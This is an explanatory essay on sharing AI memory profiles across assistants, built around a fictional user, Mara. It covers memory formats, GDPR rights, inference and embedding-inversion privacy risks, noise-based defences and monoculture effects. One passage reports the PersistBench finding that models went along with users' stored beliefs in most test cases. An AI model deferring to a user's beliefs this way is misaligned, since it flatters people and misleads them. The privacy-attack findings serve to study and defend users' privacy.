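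DTI began with conversations because they are concrete and already valuable, as Tech Policy Press' *We need to control personal AI data* explains. A message has an author, a time and a text, but an assistant's conclusions about someone have no such obvious structure. DTI's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) notes that the data that customises an agent can be richer than a chat history and much harder to locate. It may be spread across the agent's memory, its files and the rules that limit what it can do. The article calls progress so far "inconsistent and very incomplete".

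*Portable AI Memory (PAM)* (Gines, 2026), a proposal from one developer, describes a file format for the conclusions themselves. Each memory has a type, such as "fact" or "preference", and a source. Optional fields can record whether the user stated something or a language model inferred it, and which conversation it came from. The file can also mark one entry as contradicting or replacing another. Mara's two diet entries could therefore stay in the same file with a link marked "contradicts".

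Recording a contradiction does not tell an assistant which entry to use, and the format leaves other things open too:

- It recognises duplicates by comparing the texts after removing differences in capital letters and spacing. "Vegetarian" matches "vegetarian", but "doesn't eat meat" counts as a new entry.
- An entry's confidence can fall over time, and the file can record whether the decline is linear or exponential. It doesn't record the rate, so one assistant could treat a year-old entry as reliable while another ignores it.
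- A "domain" field can mark an entry as professional or personal, which would roughly separate Mara's team lunches from her dinners at home. Finer distinctions need custom fields, which another assistant may not understand.

The format can also carry optional numerical vectors, but the text always takes priority. A vector is meaningful only within the model that produced it, so a new assistant would usually compute its own vectors from the text.

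Researchers were trying to share user models between recommender systems before language models became common. *Mediation of User Models for Enhanced Personalization in Recommender Systems* (Berkovsky, Kuflik and Ricci, 2008) proposed translating data from one system into a form that another could use, which improved recommendations under some conditions. A 2011 survey by Carmagnola, Cena and Gena covers both translation and the main alternative, a common format. Direct translation between ten systems requires 90 translators, one for each direction of each pair. A common format requires only 20, one into the format and one out of it for each system, but all ten must use its terms in the same way.

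Neither approach became standard in consumer products. Systems described people in incompatible ways, and companies had little commercial reason to make their profiles easy for a competitor to use. Language models make translating profiles between systems much easier because they can read almost any description of a person, but they can also misread it.

### A store that answers narrow questions

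The Global Memory Workshop proposes a store that the user controls and that assistants can query but not copy in full. If Mara used one, it would work in three stages:

1. **Observation.** With her permission, the store records possible entries together with their origin, such as the lunch message behind "vegetarian".
2. **Digestion.** A program removes repetition, links related entries and handles conflicts. It keeps what Mara declared strictly separate from what a model inferred, and she can see and correct the inferences.
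3. **Serving.** When an assistant asks for information, one component checks its permissions and another selects the least information that will do. A log records which assistant saw what, and when.

Suppose the booking assistant asks the store what to consider for Mara's dinner with colleagues on Friday. The store could return that she eats vegetarian food with colleagues and is allergic to nuts, leaving out the chicken she eats at home and her injured knee. Because the request mentions colleagues, the conflict over her diet doesn't arise. If the request mentioned only "dinner on Friday", the store would have to return both diet entries or find out who was coming.

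The design makes conflicts easier to investigate but doesn't resolve them. The workshop lists conflict handling among the tasks of the digestion stage but gives no rule for it, so the store would still need one of the methods for merging profiles or acting under uncertainty. The store's manager would also have a lot of influence, because if the manager wrongly decided that "vegetarian" applied everywhere, every assistant that asked would get the same wrong answer. The workshop warns that errors could spread this way and calls for a shared procedure for correcting them.

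An entry can be wrong even when its source is known. One of the workshop's examples is a child's vaccination record from a licensed clinic, last updated on 2 February 2026 and marked "confirmed". It lists a flu vaccination on 12 October 2026, eight months after that update. The date is presumably a typo, but an assistant that trusted confirmed entries from clinics would accept it. A simple check for completed events dated after the record's last update would catch the error.

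Earlier projects also tried to put users in charge of their data. Solid, for example, lets people keep data in personal online stores, or "pods", and grant or revoke access. According to the workshop, such projects stalled because people found hosting their own store difficult, few services supported pods, and users had limited ways to set permissions in ordinary language. Many systems also relied on people to keep entering data about themselves. In the workshop's view, language models make the idea more practical because people can state or change a preference in conversation. A common store is also more useful for agents that work across many apps.

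Revoking access has a limited effect because the booking assistant can save the answers it receives in its own memory. If Mara withdraws its access in June, it gets no new answers, but it may still have the ones from May. The workshop leaves open how a withdrawal of consent should spread to other connected tools. Even narrow answers can reveal more about her than they state.

### Why assistants can read the same entry differently

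Assistants that share a store have the same text, but they may interpret it differently. Suppose the store contains Mara's remark "The knee is what it is, I guess." One assistant might read this as mild irritation and suggest a short run, while another might read it as distress and suggest seeing a doctor. Factual entries can be ambiguous too. Vadnere and Lonarkar give the example "The deadline was moved, but only if the client signs off", which doesn't show whether the client has since signed off.

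They propose to settle such questions once, when the system saves the entry, instead of leaving them to every model that reads it. They call this memory canonicalization. One language model rewrites the entry as separate statements with explicit conditions and dates, and records any emotion and its strength in separate fields. Other programs check that the rewriting hasn't changed the meaning. The system then compares the new entry with existing ones. It always keeps the original text.

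Vadnere and Lonarkar tested the idea on 176 synthetic entries. Models from three families read three versions of each entry: the original, one with only the ambiguities removed, and one in fully canonical form. Full canonicalization raised the score for emotional consistency between models by 0.050 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.086, p = 0.010).

However, this was one of six comparisons, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that one looks significant by chance. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, giving about 0.0083. The result narrowly missed that threshold and also failed two less strict corrections. None of the comparisons of factual consistency was significant, even without correction. Vadnere and Lonarkar call the results exploratory and want a larger, preregistered study with independent judges. A useful effect is still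 possible, but their pilot gives no good reason yet to expect one.

Consistent readings could still be inaccurate. Vadnere and Lonarkar acknowledge that their method can replace many separate interpretations with a single biased one, though keeping the original text lets someone check that interpretation.

Other work gives more direct evidence that memories don't transfer cleanly between models. Vadnere and Lonarkar describe MemCollab, whose developers found that agents did worse at tasks when they simply shared memories across different underlying models. MemCollab instead compares how several models reasoned through the same task and keeps what is useful to all of them. This works for lessons about solving problems, but a fact like Mara's allergy involves no such reasoning to compare. In another experiment, across ten model families, an assistant's tone and persona shifted when one model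 took over a conversation from another, even though both used the same external memory.

### What EU law lets a user see, correct and take away

If Mara lives in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her rights over her profiles. Article 15 lets her get a copy of the personal data a company holds about her, and under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on access, this includes inferred data. Article 16 lets her have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. She could therefore ask the company to add "only with colleagues" to "vegetarian", even if it insisted that the entry was not strictly false.

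Article 20, the right to data portability, is narrower because it covers only data that the person has "provided" to the company. In 2017 guidelines that the Board later endorsed, EU data protection authorities interpreted this to include data that a company observes as someone uses its service, such as activity logs or a fitness tracker's heart-rate readings. They excluded what the company infers from such data.

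| Mara's data | Access | Correction | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| the nut allergy she declared to the coach | yes | yes, if wrong or incomplete | yes |
| the work assistant's log of her lunch orders | yes | yes, if wrong or incomplete | yes |
| "vegetarian", which the work assistant inferred | yes | yes, though the two sides may disagree about whether an inference is wrong | generally no |

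Mara can therefore see the work assistant's conclusion and challenge it, but she generally has no right to receive it in a machine-readable form that another assistant could import. Companies can offer more. Anthropic includes all memory data in its exports, and under DTI's principles, users could transfer any personal data that a service uses to customise its behaviour. A new assistant could also reach the same conclusion from the lunch log, which Mara has the right to take with her.

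Portability applies only when the company processes the data by automated means and relies on the person's consent or a contract with them. Gemini's memory seems to meet the consent condition. Google's privacy notice now lists Memory among the features that rely on consent, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' policies.

Article 20 also lets people have their data sent directly from one company to another where this is technically feasible. DTI's *A turning point for AI portability* reports that this rarely happens and says technical difficulty is probably no longer a good excuse. The GDPR does not require the receiving company to accept the data or use a compatible system.

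Corrections may not follow the data either. Under Article 19, a company that corrects an entry must normally notify everyone it has disclosed that entry to. If the work assistant's maker had sent "vegetarian" directly to the coach's maker, it would have to pass on Mara's correction. But if Mara pasted the entry into the coach herself, the work assistant's maker disclosed it only to her, so she would probably have to correct the coach's copy herself.

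These rights may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse or charge for access requests when people abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. Companies might try to use such a rule against people who request their profiles only because they want to switch to a competitor. Other proposals would expand users' rights. DTI notes that the Open Markets Institute and others have asked the Commission to apply the Digital Markets Act to chatbots and virtual assistants. The act requires the largest platforms to offer continuous, real-time portability for the services it covers.

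## What a shared profile gives away

When the coach tells the booking assistant about Mara's nut allergy, it may also pass on other information about her. In May, she told the coach that her heart sometimes flutters when she runs and that she is afraid something is wrong. She has told nobody else. Whether the booking assistant receives this information too depends partly on the form in which the coach shares what it knows.

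| What the coach shares | What it might contain | What the recipient could learn besides the allergy |
|---|---|---|
| transcript | whole chats in Mara's own words | the worry, other topics, and facts that her wording merely suggests |
| text summary | "Allergic to nuts. Hurt her knee in March. Worried about her heart." | whatever else the coach kept, including its guesses |
| structured field | allergy: nuts | little from one field, but a few fields together can identify her |
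| numerical vector | a long list of numbers computed from a memory entry | often the wording of the entry, if it is short |
| single answer | "no nuts" | little from one answer, more from many |

A summary can be as intimate as a full transcript. About half of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues collected described the user's mental life.

### Facts that the user never stated

*Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Staab, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich, showed early on how much language models can infer about people from ordinary text. The study had nine models read 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and infer eight attributes of the writers, including age, income and location. In one example, someone complained about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make that manoeuvre. The best model's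 first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95% of the time. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers. They could still infer many attributes after anonymisation tools had removed explicit personal details.

The comments came from forums likely to contain such clues, and the researchers checked the answers against their own reading of the profiles, so the rate for Mara's lunch orders could be much lower. Still, facts like location seem far easier to infer than personality, which models inferred poorly even from long interviews. Photos can give away facts too. *Position* (2025), which argues that privacy research focuses too much on memorised training data, describes a trend of people uploading pictures of dimly lit bars and street corners to ChatGPT, which often identified the place. Mara's photos of her dinners might show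 where she eats.

Even a short reply to a hotel can reveal private information about the user. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five models the memories of invented users and had them answer routine messages about lodging, travel, meals and meetings. Some memories pointed to a sensitive attribute, such as diabetes or financial distress, that the reply did not need to reflect. A separate model then read only the reply and made at most three guesses about the sender's private attributes. In one example, the assistant never mentions diabetes but asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies.

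The models had instructions not to overshare in the following results:

| Model | Reply named the attribute | Guesser inferred the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

Without those instructions, the guesser inferred the attribute in 19% to 61% of cases. Both columns count a case as a leak if any of five replies revealed the attribute. The last column also subtracts the rate at which the guesser named the attribute when the memories contained nothing sensitive. A hotel clerk who gets only one reply and isn't looking for secrets would presumably learn less.

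The wording of the memories also mattered. When GPT-6.1 Sol had a bare statement such as "The person has type 1 diabetes", the guesser's first guess was right in 14.0% of cases. With a more detailed record, it was right in 21.0%, perhaps because the details gave the model more needs to accommodate. Deleting the condition's name from the detailed record only lowered this to 20.6%. Context that helps prevent conflicts between profiles, such as what would have stopped an assistant from applying "vegetarian" to Mara's dinners at home, can therefore also give more away.

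### Recovering text from vectors

A memory entry can often identify its user even after it is converted into a list of numbers, called a vector. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that guesses the text behind a vector, computes the vector of its guess, and uses the difference between the two vectors to correct the guess. After repeated corrections, it exactly recovered 92% of passages of 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words. It also recovered 89% of the full names in short extracts from clinical notes, where the names were fake ones that other researchers had inserted.

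When an OpenAI model converted the text to vectors, the rate of exact recovery fell from 61% for passages of about 32 tokens to 8% for passages averaging 81. Mara's entry, "allergic to nuts", is only a few tokens long, so its length gives it little protection. An attacker may not even need a trained program to recover an entry that short, because anyone who can query the same model can compute vectors for a list of likely entries and look for a match.

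In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted the method to newer commercial models and texts of 60 to 80 characters. The adapted method exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones from the vectors of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The rates for Mistral's model were 31.6% and 18.5%. Stock phrases like "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health prompts easier to recover. These rates are lower than the 92% from 2023, but they don't show that newer vectors are safer, because this attack made at most five corrections and used different texts. An inexact reconstruction can also reveal a sensitive detail, though Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often this happened.

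Attackers also need less access than they once did. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) lists later methods that work with a substitute for the original model, or with a few leaked pairs of texts and vectors. All these results concern vectors computed from a single text, so they don't show how much someone could recover from a vector that summarises hundreds of Mara's choices.

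### What two profiles reveal together

Suppose a shared store gives the booking assistant two entries to help it plan a weekend away for Mara's team. One is a private appointment from the work assistant's calendar, at an address that houses dozens of medical practices. The other is a setting from the coach that caps her heart rate at 130 during exercise. The appointment could be with a dentist, and the cap could be because of her knee. Together, they suggest she is seeing a heart specialist.

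Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance she is seeing a heart specialist is 2% before the booking assistant reads anything, and that each entry is ten times as likely if she is seeing one than if she isn't. Either entry alone raises the chance to 17%. Both together raise it to 67%, if the entries are independent given whether she is seeing a specialist. This is the same Bayesian fusion used to work out whether Mara is a vegetarian, so an assistant that merges evidence well will also be good at inferring what she hasn't told it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites research showing that such leaks can accumulate over repeated interactions.

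Removing her name from the profiles may not prevent someone from linking them either. Staab and colleagues cite an older finding that a few attributes, such as location, gender and date of birth, uniquely identify half of the US population. If the booking assistant knows two of these and the coach knows the third, joining their records could identify her.

A conflict can also reveal whom Mara chose to tell. When she moves a meeting to make room for the appointment, her employer-provided work assistant asks whether anything is wrong, and she replies that she is in perfect health. A shared store now has "no health concerns" from the work assistant and "worried about her heart" from the coach. Anyone who reads both entries learns that she is worried and that she kept this from her employer. Even a note that her assistants disagree about her health would raise suspicion. Recording the source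 of each entry and linking contradictory ones makes conflicts easier to resolve, but it also creates a record of what she withheld and from whom.

The store could hide the coach's entry from the work assistant, but it would then have to respond exactly as if the entry didn't exist, because "access denied" would reveal that something was hidden. An assistant that checks for allergies and receives "no entry" therefore can't tell whether Mara has none or has kept one private, so it still has to ask her. Exchanging only predictions wouldn't fully protect her privacy either. If the coach unexpectedly predicts that she will turn down a hill walk, the other assistant may work out why.

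### Which information belongs where

Mara would want the coach to pass on her allergy but not her worry, although both are health information and she told both to the same assistant. Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) explains the difference. In this theory, sharing information breaches privacy when it violates the norms of the setting in which the person gave it. Applying the theory means asking who is sending the information to whom, whom it is about, what kind it is, and on what terms the person gave it.

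Mara mentioned the allergy so that nobody would feed her nuts. Passing it to the booking assistant, and from there to a restaurant, serves that purpose. The work assistant also needs to know when it orders lunch, though the instruction "no nuts" would be enough. She mentioned her heart to find out whether she should keep running. A restaurant has no use for that, and her employer could use it against her. But if she collapsed during a run, she would probably want a paramedic to know, so marking the entry "never share" would also be wrong.

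Rules based on topic can't make this distinction. If Claude's setting for sensitive topics were the only control, Claude would keep both of Mara's entries or neither. Rules based on ownership don't help either. Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, describe a shared memory store from Microsoft that labels each entry private or public. It got 96% of these labels right in a test with invented users. But an owner's private entries are open to her through any assistant, whichever one recorded them, so the rule stops other people from seeing Mara's entries but doesn't stop her work assistant from seeing the coach's.

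The store's designers can use contextual integrity to work out what to ask, but the answers are often missing. People have had almost no time to work out what an AI coach may tell a booking assistant, compared with what a doctor may tell an employer. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* makes the related point that existing privacy frameworks assume each app keeps its own data, and so fit poorly when memory persists across services. A store may therefore have to ask Mara, which adds to the questions she already gets.

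### What users do to protect themselves

Some users already manage these boundaries themselves. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in Chinese, mainly about ChatGPT. Participants were generally happy for an assistant to remember coding formats or how they liked documents written. They varied in what they withheld, which included bank details, unpublished papers, political views and home addresses. One refused memory altogether and wanted every task to be independent.

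Several participants feared what an assistant might infer from what they did share. One worried that fragments such as a school and a student ID could be combined into a comprehensive profile, and another compared being subject to such inferences to "running naked". Participants wanted to see each inference and the system's confidence in it, and to be able to delete it. Some wanted to switch between separate identities for different purposes. One asked to be warned whenever new information would change a stored memory, so they could accept or reject the change.

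To protect themselves, users need to understand how an assistant's memory works, and many didn't. Some believed that an assistant forgets everything when a conversation ends, which could lead them to reveal more than they meant to. Others thought that their chats were added directly to the model's training data.

The participants were 19 to 27 years old and mostly students with above-average education, so the study can't show how common these views are. Zhang and colleagues also expect attitudes to vary between cultures and legal systems. The interviews didn't cover several assistants sharing one profile, but people who withhold information from one assistant would presumably object if it got that information from another.

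### Sharing less

A store can answer narrow queries, giving each assistant only the facts its task needs, but it has to identify those facts correctly and may leave out something important. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish more than a million possible profiles, so the store has to limit how much it reveals in total as well as in each reply. The assistant's own message to the restaurant can also reveal private details. Huang and colleagues suggest withholding memories that the task doesn't need, or having a second model remove revealing details before the message goes out. An assistant can also leave out the reason for a request, for instance by asking whether a hotel room has a fridge without mentioning medication.

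**Local processing.** Software on Mara's own device can read her full history and send out only what a task requires. DTI describes context-use, an open-source tool from the company Fabric that runs locally and turns archives of chats and Instagram stories into context for AI agents, so the agents don't need access to her accounts. But if an agent runs on a company's servers, the context it receives still leaves the device. OpenAI (2026) published a privacy hackathon proposal for Ghost, an on-device agent that would warn people what others could infer from a text before they submit it. Local tools also make the device a target, since anyone who unlocks it may find the whole archive.

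The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, built an open-source tool called Selective Memory for people who want to move only some of their chats to a new assistant. According to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), the tool reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file on the user's device and uses keywords and simple patterns to flag conversations about subjects such as health, money and location. The user chooses which conversations to keep and what to black out, then downloads the edited file for the new service. CDT calls the tool "a demonstration to prompt action from prominent AI companies".

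The tool requires Python, a programming language that many people would have to install, and users have to review conversations one by one. Its categories may also miss what is dangerous in a particular place, such as ethnicity or protest activity in a conflict zone. A more basic limit is that keywords find topics, not inferences. They would probably flag "My heart flutters when I run", but they could easily miss "Keep me under 130 for now", half of the evidence behind the booking assistant's guess. They might also flag the allergy, and if Mara removed every health conversation to be safe, the new assistant would have the same dangerous gap as the old one. Once she uploads the clean file, the new company's terms apply to whatever is left in it.

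### Adding noise, and the conflicts it creates

Another defence is to make answers deliberately unreliable. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much an answer can reveal. In the version that suits Mara's store, changing the true value can change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy.

For a yes-or-no preference, such as whether Mara likes spicy food, the simplest method is randomised response, a technique from survey research. The store sends the true answer with probability

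p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε)

and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, p is 2.718/3.718, or 73%. At ε = 3, it is 95%. An assistant that thought both answers equally likely beforehand can't be more than 73% sure after one answer at ε = 1, which lets Mara plausibly deny what it received.

Repeated queries weaken this protection. If the store draws fresh noise each time, the values of ε add up, so three answers at ε = 1 can reveal as much as one answer at ε = 3. After eleven answers at ε = 1, the most common answer would be right about 95% of the time.

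Fresh noise also creates conflicts. Two assistants that send the same query get different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), even though the store holds a single correct value.

| ε | True answer sent | Two assistants get different answers | Three assistants don't all get the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 39% | 59% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% | 14% |

The added noise causes these conflicts, so they aren't evidence about Mara's tastes. If the assistants know ε, they know each answer's error rate exactly and can combine the answers by Bayesian fusion. But someone could break the protection the same way, so resolving the conflict uses up the privacy that the noise provided. The store could instead draw the noise once and give every assistant the same answer. That would prevent both the conflicts and any averaging out of the noise, but if the answer were false, all three assistants would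 share the error.

Adding noise to vectors can also protect them. Morris and colleagues found a noise level that cut their reconstruction score to 13% of its original value while making search only about 2% worse. That test may overstate the protection against newer attacks. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) presents an attack designed for noisy vectors that removes the noise as part of reconstructing the text.

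Randomised response works best for statistics about many people, where the errors largely cancel out and nobody acts on a single answer, but assistants routinely do. A wrong answer about spicy food might spoil one dinner. If the store also randomised its answers about Mara's nut allergy, about one in twenty assistants would be told that she can eat nuts, even at ε = 3.

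## Whether one profile is better than several

Mara's nut allergy is a good reason to give all her assistants a common profile, one set of entries that they all read and act on, but her worry about her heart is a good reason not to. The case for a common profile is that assistants with fuller evidence serve a user better, that every assistant should know facts like allergies, and that users would repeat themselves less and could correct errors in one place and switch services more easily.

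Only the first claim needs a whole common profile. The allergy needs one shared entry, which the coach can pass on without reading Mara's lunch orders. Saving users from repeating themselves also takes only some shared entries. OpenAI wants ChatGPT's memory to let people say something only once, and to keep acting on a preference such as being vegetarian. This saves effort with a home address, but with Mara's diet it would apply a habit from team lunches to her meals at home, and correcting that would take up the effort she had saved.

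Correcting errors in one place would help a user who is wrongly listed as "vegetarian" in two profiles. But even a single product, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, can store the same information in several places.

Chris Riley of DTI argued in Tech Policy Press in August 2025 that people will become less willing to leave a service as more of its value comes from knowing them, though he saw no significant lock-in at the time. If Mara can export her profiles, having three would protect her from lock-in as well as having one.

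### What pooling gained for 15 people

The claim about fuller evidence has some experimental support. In *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 people downloaded their own records from Amazon, Google and Twitter/X. Agents built on Claude Code then did two tasks using records from either one platform or several.

In the first task, the agent read a year of someone's activity and ranked a list of products. The list mixed what the person bought in the next three months with 40 similar products. One version of the agent saw only Amazon records. The other also saw Google searches, shopping activity and YouTube history, except for the last week before the purchases. In the second task, the agent recommended YouTube videos, half based on interests the person had already shown on YouTube and half on interests they might have.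 Participants watched the videos without knowing which records the recommendations were based on, and said whether they would want to watch each one.

| Measure | One platform | Several platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon: a real purchase among the top five | 86.6% | 90.0% |
| Amazon: share of real purchases in the top five | 60.1% | 63.9% |
| YouTube: all videos wanted | 53.3% | 61.6% |
| YouTube: familiar interests | 61.5% | 64.6% |
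| YouTube: new interests | 45.3% | 58.3% |

The largest gain, 13 points, was for new interests, where YouTube's own records should help least. Wang and colleagues call the results preliminary. The agent with records from several platforms had both more data and more varied data, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The 351 Amazon cases came from only 15 people and used overlapping years, so they provide less evidence than 351 independent cases would. The paper describes three conditions for the YouTube task but reports results for only two. The comparison was with the same agent given fewer records, so it doesn't show that the agent beats Amazon's own recommendations, which draw on data from millions of customers.

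The experiment supports letting an assistant read more records for a particular task, but it didn't test a lasting profile that several assistants share. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (Lum and Zhang, 2026) came closer to testing one. One agent recorded an invented user's preferences, another recorded their current work, and a third answered vague questions such as "What should I focus on next?" With GPT-4o, the answers scored 4.69 out of 5 for using the user's profile when the agents shared memories, and 1.05 when they didn't. But in the version without sharing, the third agent had almost no information about the user, and other parts of the system were also missing.

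An assistant with more evidence about a user also has more to misuse. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models by giving them memories of invented users. Irrelevant memories affected the median model's answers in 53% of the cases designed to test for this. In another set of cases, it went along with the user's stored beliefs about 98% of the time. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers searched for cases that cause trouble and counted a case as a failure if any of three answers went wrong.

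A strict filter, which passed on only memories whose wording closely matched the question, cut the first kind of failure from 50% to 0% on average, but raised the rate at which models failed to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. A better model may need less filtering. Claude Opus 4.5 used irrelevant memories 18% of the time and failed to use helpful ones only 2%. It still deferred to stored beliefs in 87.5% of those cases.

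### Different roles and passing moods

In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, the sociologist Erving Goffman compared everyday life to a series of performances, in which people play different roles for different audiences and try to keep those audiences apart. Mara is brisk and cheerful with her work assistant and tells the coach when she is exhausted. Both are true of her, but she chose who would see each side. Some people already divide their assistants this way. *Digital Companionship* (2025), an interview study, describes a 40-year-old woman who deliberately set up specialised AI relationships with separate boundaries, though one case doesn't show how common this is.

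A shared store could respect these boundaries by showing each assistant only one part of Mara's profile. But it would need a record of the boundaries, and she has never put most of hers into words. With separate assistants, she can keep to them without explaining them.

A passing mood can also turn into a lasting label, a risk that the Global Memory Workshop calls "identity hardening". After a bad week, Mara tells the work assistant that she is hopeless at her job. If this enters a shared profile, the coach may start setting her easier goals too. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 179 incidents from 146 people who had wanted an assistant to forget something. The researchers recruited people who had wanted this, so the study doesn't show how common it is. Some had revealed more than they intended while distressed, short of sleep or drunk. The incidents fell into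 15 categories, including negative self-image and emotional vulnerability. Even within one subject, someone might be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in tech, but not that they are looking for another job.

If her three assistants shared one store, Mara could keep such remarks from all of them with a single rule instead of setting each assistant separately. Xu and colleagues built a filter, FENCE, that keeps conversations in chosen categories out of memory. Fifteen people who tried it found it easier to use and more trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards. But FENCE excludes whole conversations, and by default it does so for all 15 categories, including health. Unless Mara changed the defaults, the filter would probably keep her allergy out of memory along with her bad week.

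### How far one error travels

A common store spreads false entries as easily as true ones. If a colleague borrows Mara's tablet and the work assistant concludes that she loves golf, all three assistants may start suggesting golf. But the store also spreads her correction, and three assistants give her more chances to notice the mistake. Suppose she would take six months on average to notice it if one assistant acted on it. If three did, and each was as likely to reveal it as the one assistant, she would notice after two months on average. The total amount of wrong behaviour would be the same, since three assistants acting on the error for two months equals one acting on it for six.

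This balance fails for errors she can't see. If the store wrongly says "no allergies", she won't find the mistake in a booking confirmation, and three assistants will leave out the warning instead of one for as long as the entry remains.

Contradictions between separate profiles can expose some errors. Research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm, helps show how valuable independence is. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that hire in random order, each choosing one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate shared one.

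Their theorem has two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, some shared ranking is more accurate than the private ones and each firm would choose it whatever the other did, even though the two firms would hire better people on average if each used its own private ranking.

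Suppose, using invented numbers, that one of ten candidates is outstanding. A private ranking puts that person first 60% of the time, and the shared ranking does so 75% of the time. Otherwise, the person is equally likely to be in any of the other nine places. If both firms use the shared ranking, one of them hires the outstanding candidate 78% of the time. With two independent private rankings, the figure is 84%, because the second firm has a separate chance to spot someone the first one missed. But neither firm would gain by returning to its private ranking while the other kept using the shared one.

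Only some of the theorem's assumptions fit Mara's assistants:

| In the hiring model | For Mara's assistants |
|---|---|
| The shared ranking is more accurate than each private one. | Plausible, if the common profile draws on all the evidence. |
| Private rankings err independently. | Only partly, since assistants can share models and evidence. |
| A candidate whom one firm hires is no longer available to the other. | Seldom, because all three can suggest lentils. |
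| Each firm bears the result of its own choice. | No. Mara bears the results of all of them. |

A second opinion can still help despite these differences. Suppose Mara asks two assistants to recommend a restaurant and will recognise the ideal place if either names it. With the same accuracies, two assistants that share one profile name the same place, which is ideal 75% of the time. If they use separate profiles with independent errors, at least one names the ideal place 84% of the time.

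If their errors are correlated at 0.56, as Hossain and colleagues measured, the figure drops to 71%. The separate profiles do better only if the correlation is below about 0.38, which is possible for assistants that see different parts of her life. If the booking assistant reserves a table without consulting anyone, the common profile is better, at 75% against 60% for the separate profile.

Raghavan has since defended monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan 2026), which points out that one algorithm can combine everything the separate ones know. In the paper's hiring simulations, a combined algorithm chose slightly better candidates than separate algorithms did, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. A profile built from all of Mara's lunches and dinners should likewise be better than three partial ones. Giving every assistant the work assistant's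 profile would not have this advantage.

They take another objection more seriously. If everyone shares the same results and always picks what looks best so far, a good option that starts with bad luck may never get another chance. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, one group that shares its results is more likely than several groups learning separately to misjudge which of two options is better. With a common profile, one bad fish dinner could stop all three assistants from suggesting fish again. Competition limits this problem in hiring, because firms can't all hire the same favourite, but Mara's assistants don't compete in this way.

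A little variety in people's choices is often enough to solve this problem, and Mara sometimes ignores suggestions. The theorem also defines the separate groups' success by what someone could learn from their combined records, so Mara would get the full benefit of separate learning only if someone eventually pooled the results.

### When every assistant fails the same person

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models, but a total for a whole market can hide what happens to individuals. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure how often every system fails the same person, compared with what chance would produce:

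H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

Suppose each of three assistants is wrong about the diet of 10% of its 1,000 users, and all three have the same users.

| | Separate profiles, independent errors | One common profile |
|---|---|---|
| Users whom at least one assistant fails | 271 | 100 |
| Users whom all three fail | 1 | 100 |
| Failures in total | 300 | 300 |
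| H | 1 | 100 |

The total is the same either way, so the better arrangement depends on how much harm a failure does. Separate profiles are better for restaurant tips, because one assistant that understands Mara can make up for two that don't, and almost everyone has at least one that understands them. A common profile is better for allergies, because a single failure can put someone in hospital and the common profile exposes 171 fewer people to that risk.

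Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components raise H. Models trained for different tasks on the same people's records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples, although their error rates were nearly identical. Sharing a large pretrained model gave mixed results. In the image tests, models trained from scratch were the most likely to fail on the same images.

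As in these cases, the same person deals with every system, and average accuracy can hide the people whom all the systems fail. But the systems in the experiments shared training data and models, while Mara's assistants would share an entry about her. Sharing an entry seems more likely to concentrate failures, since a wrong entry reaches every assistant directly.

Hedden and Raghavan's main reply to worries about exclusion is that when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one, whatever algorithms the firms use. But the number of users whom assistants can serve well is not fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that exclusion could increase in such cases, and give the example of film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor.

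### Who holds the store

Whoever holds a common profile gains power over the user and over other services. The Global Memory Workshop warns that if a few AI companies hold people's profiles, switching will become harder, and schools and clinics may have to rent access to information about their own users. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an AI provider processing someone's pooled records could know more about them than any earlier platform did. Apps can connect without sharing this much. "Sign in with ChatGPT" gives another app the user's name, email address and picture, but OpenAI says it does not share conversations or memory.
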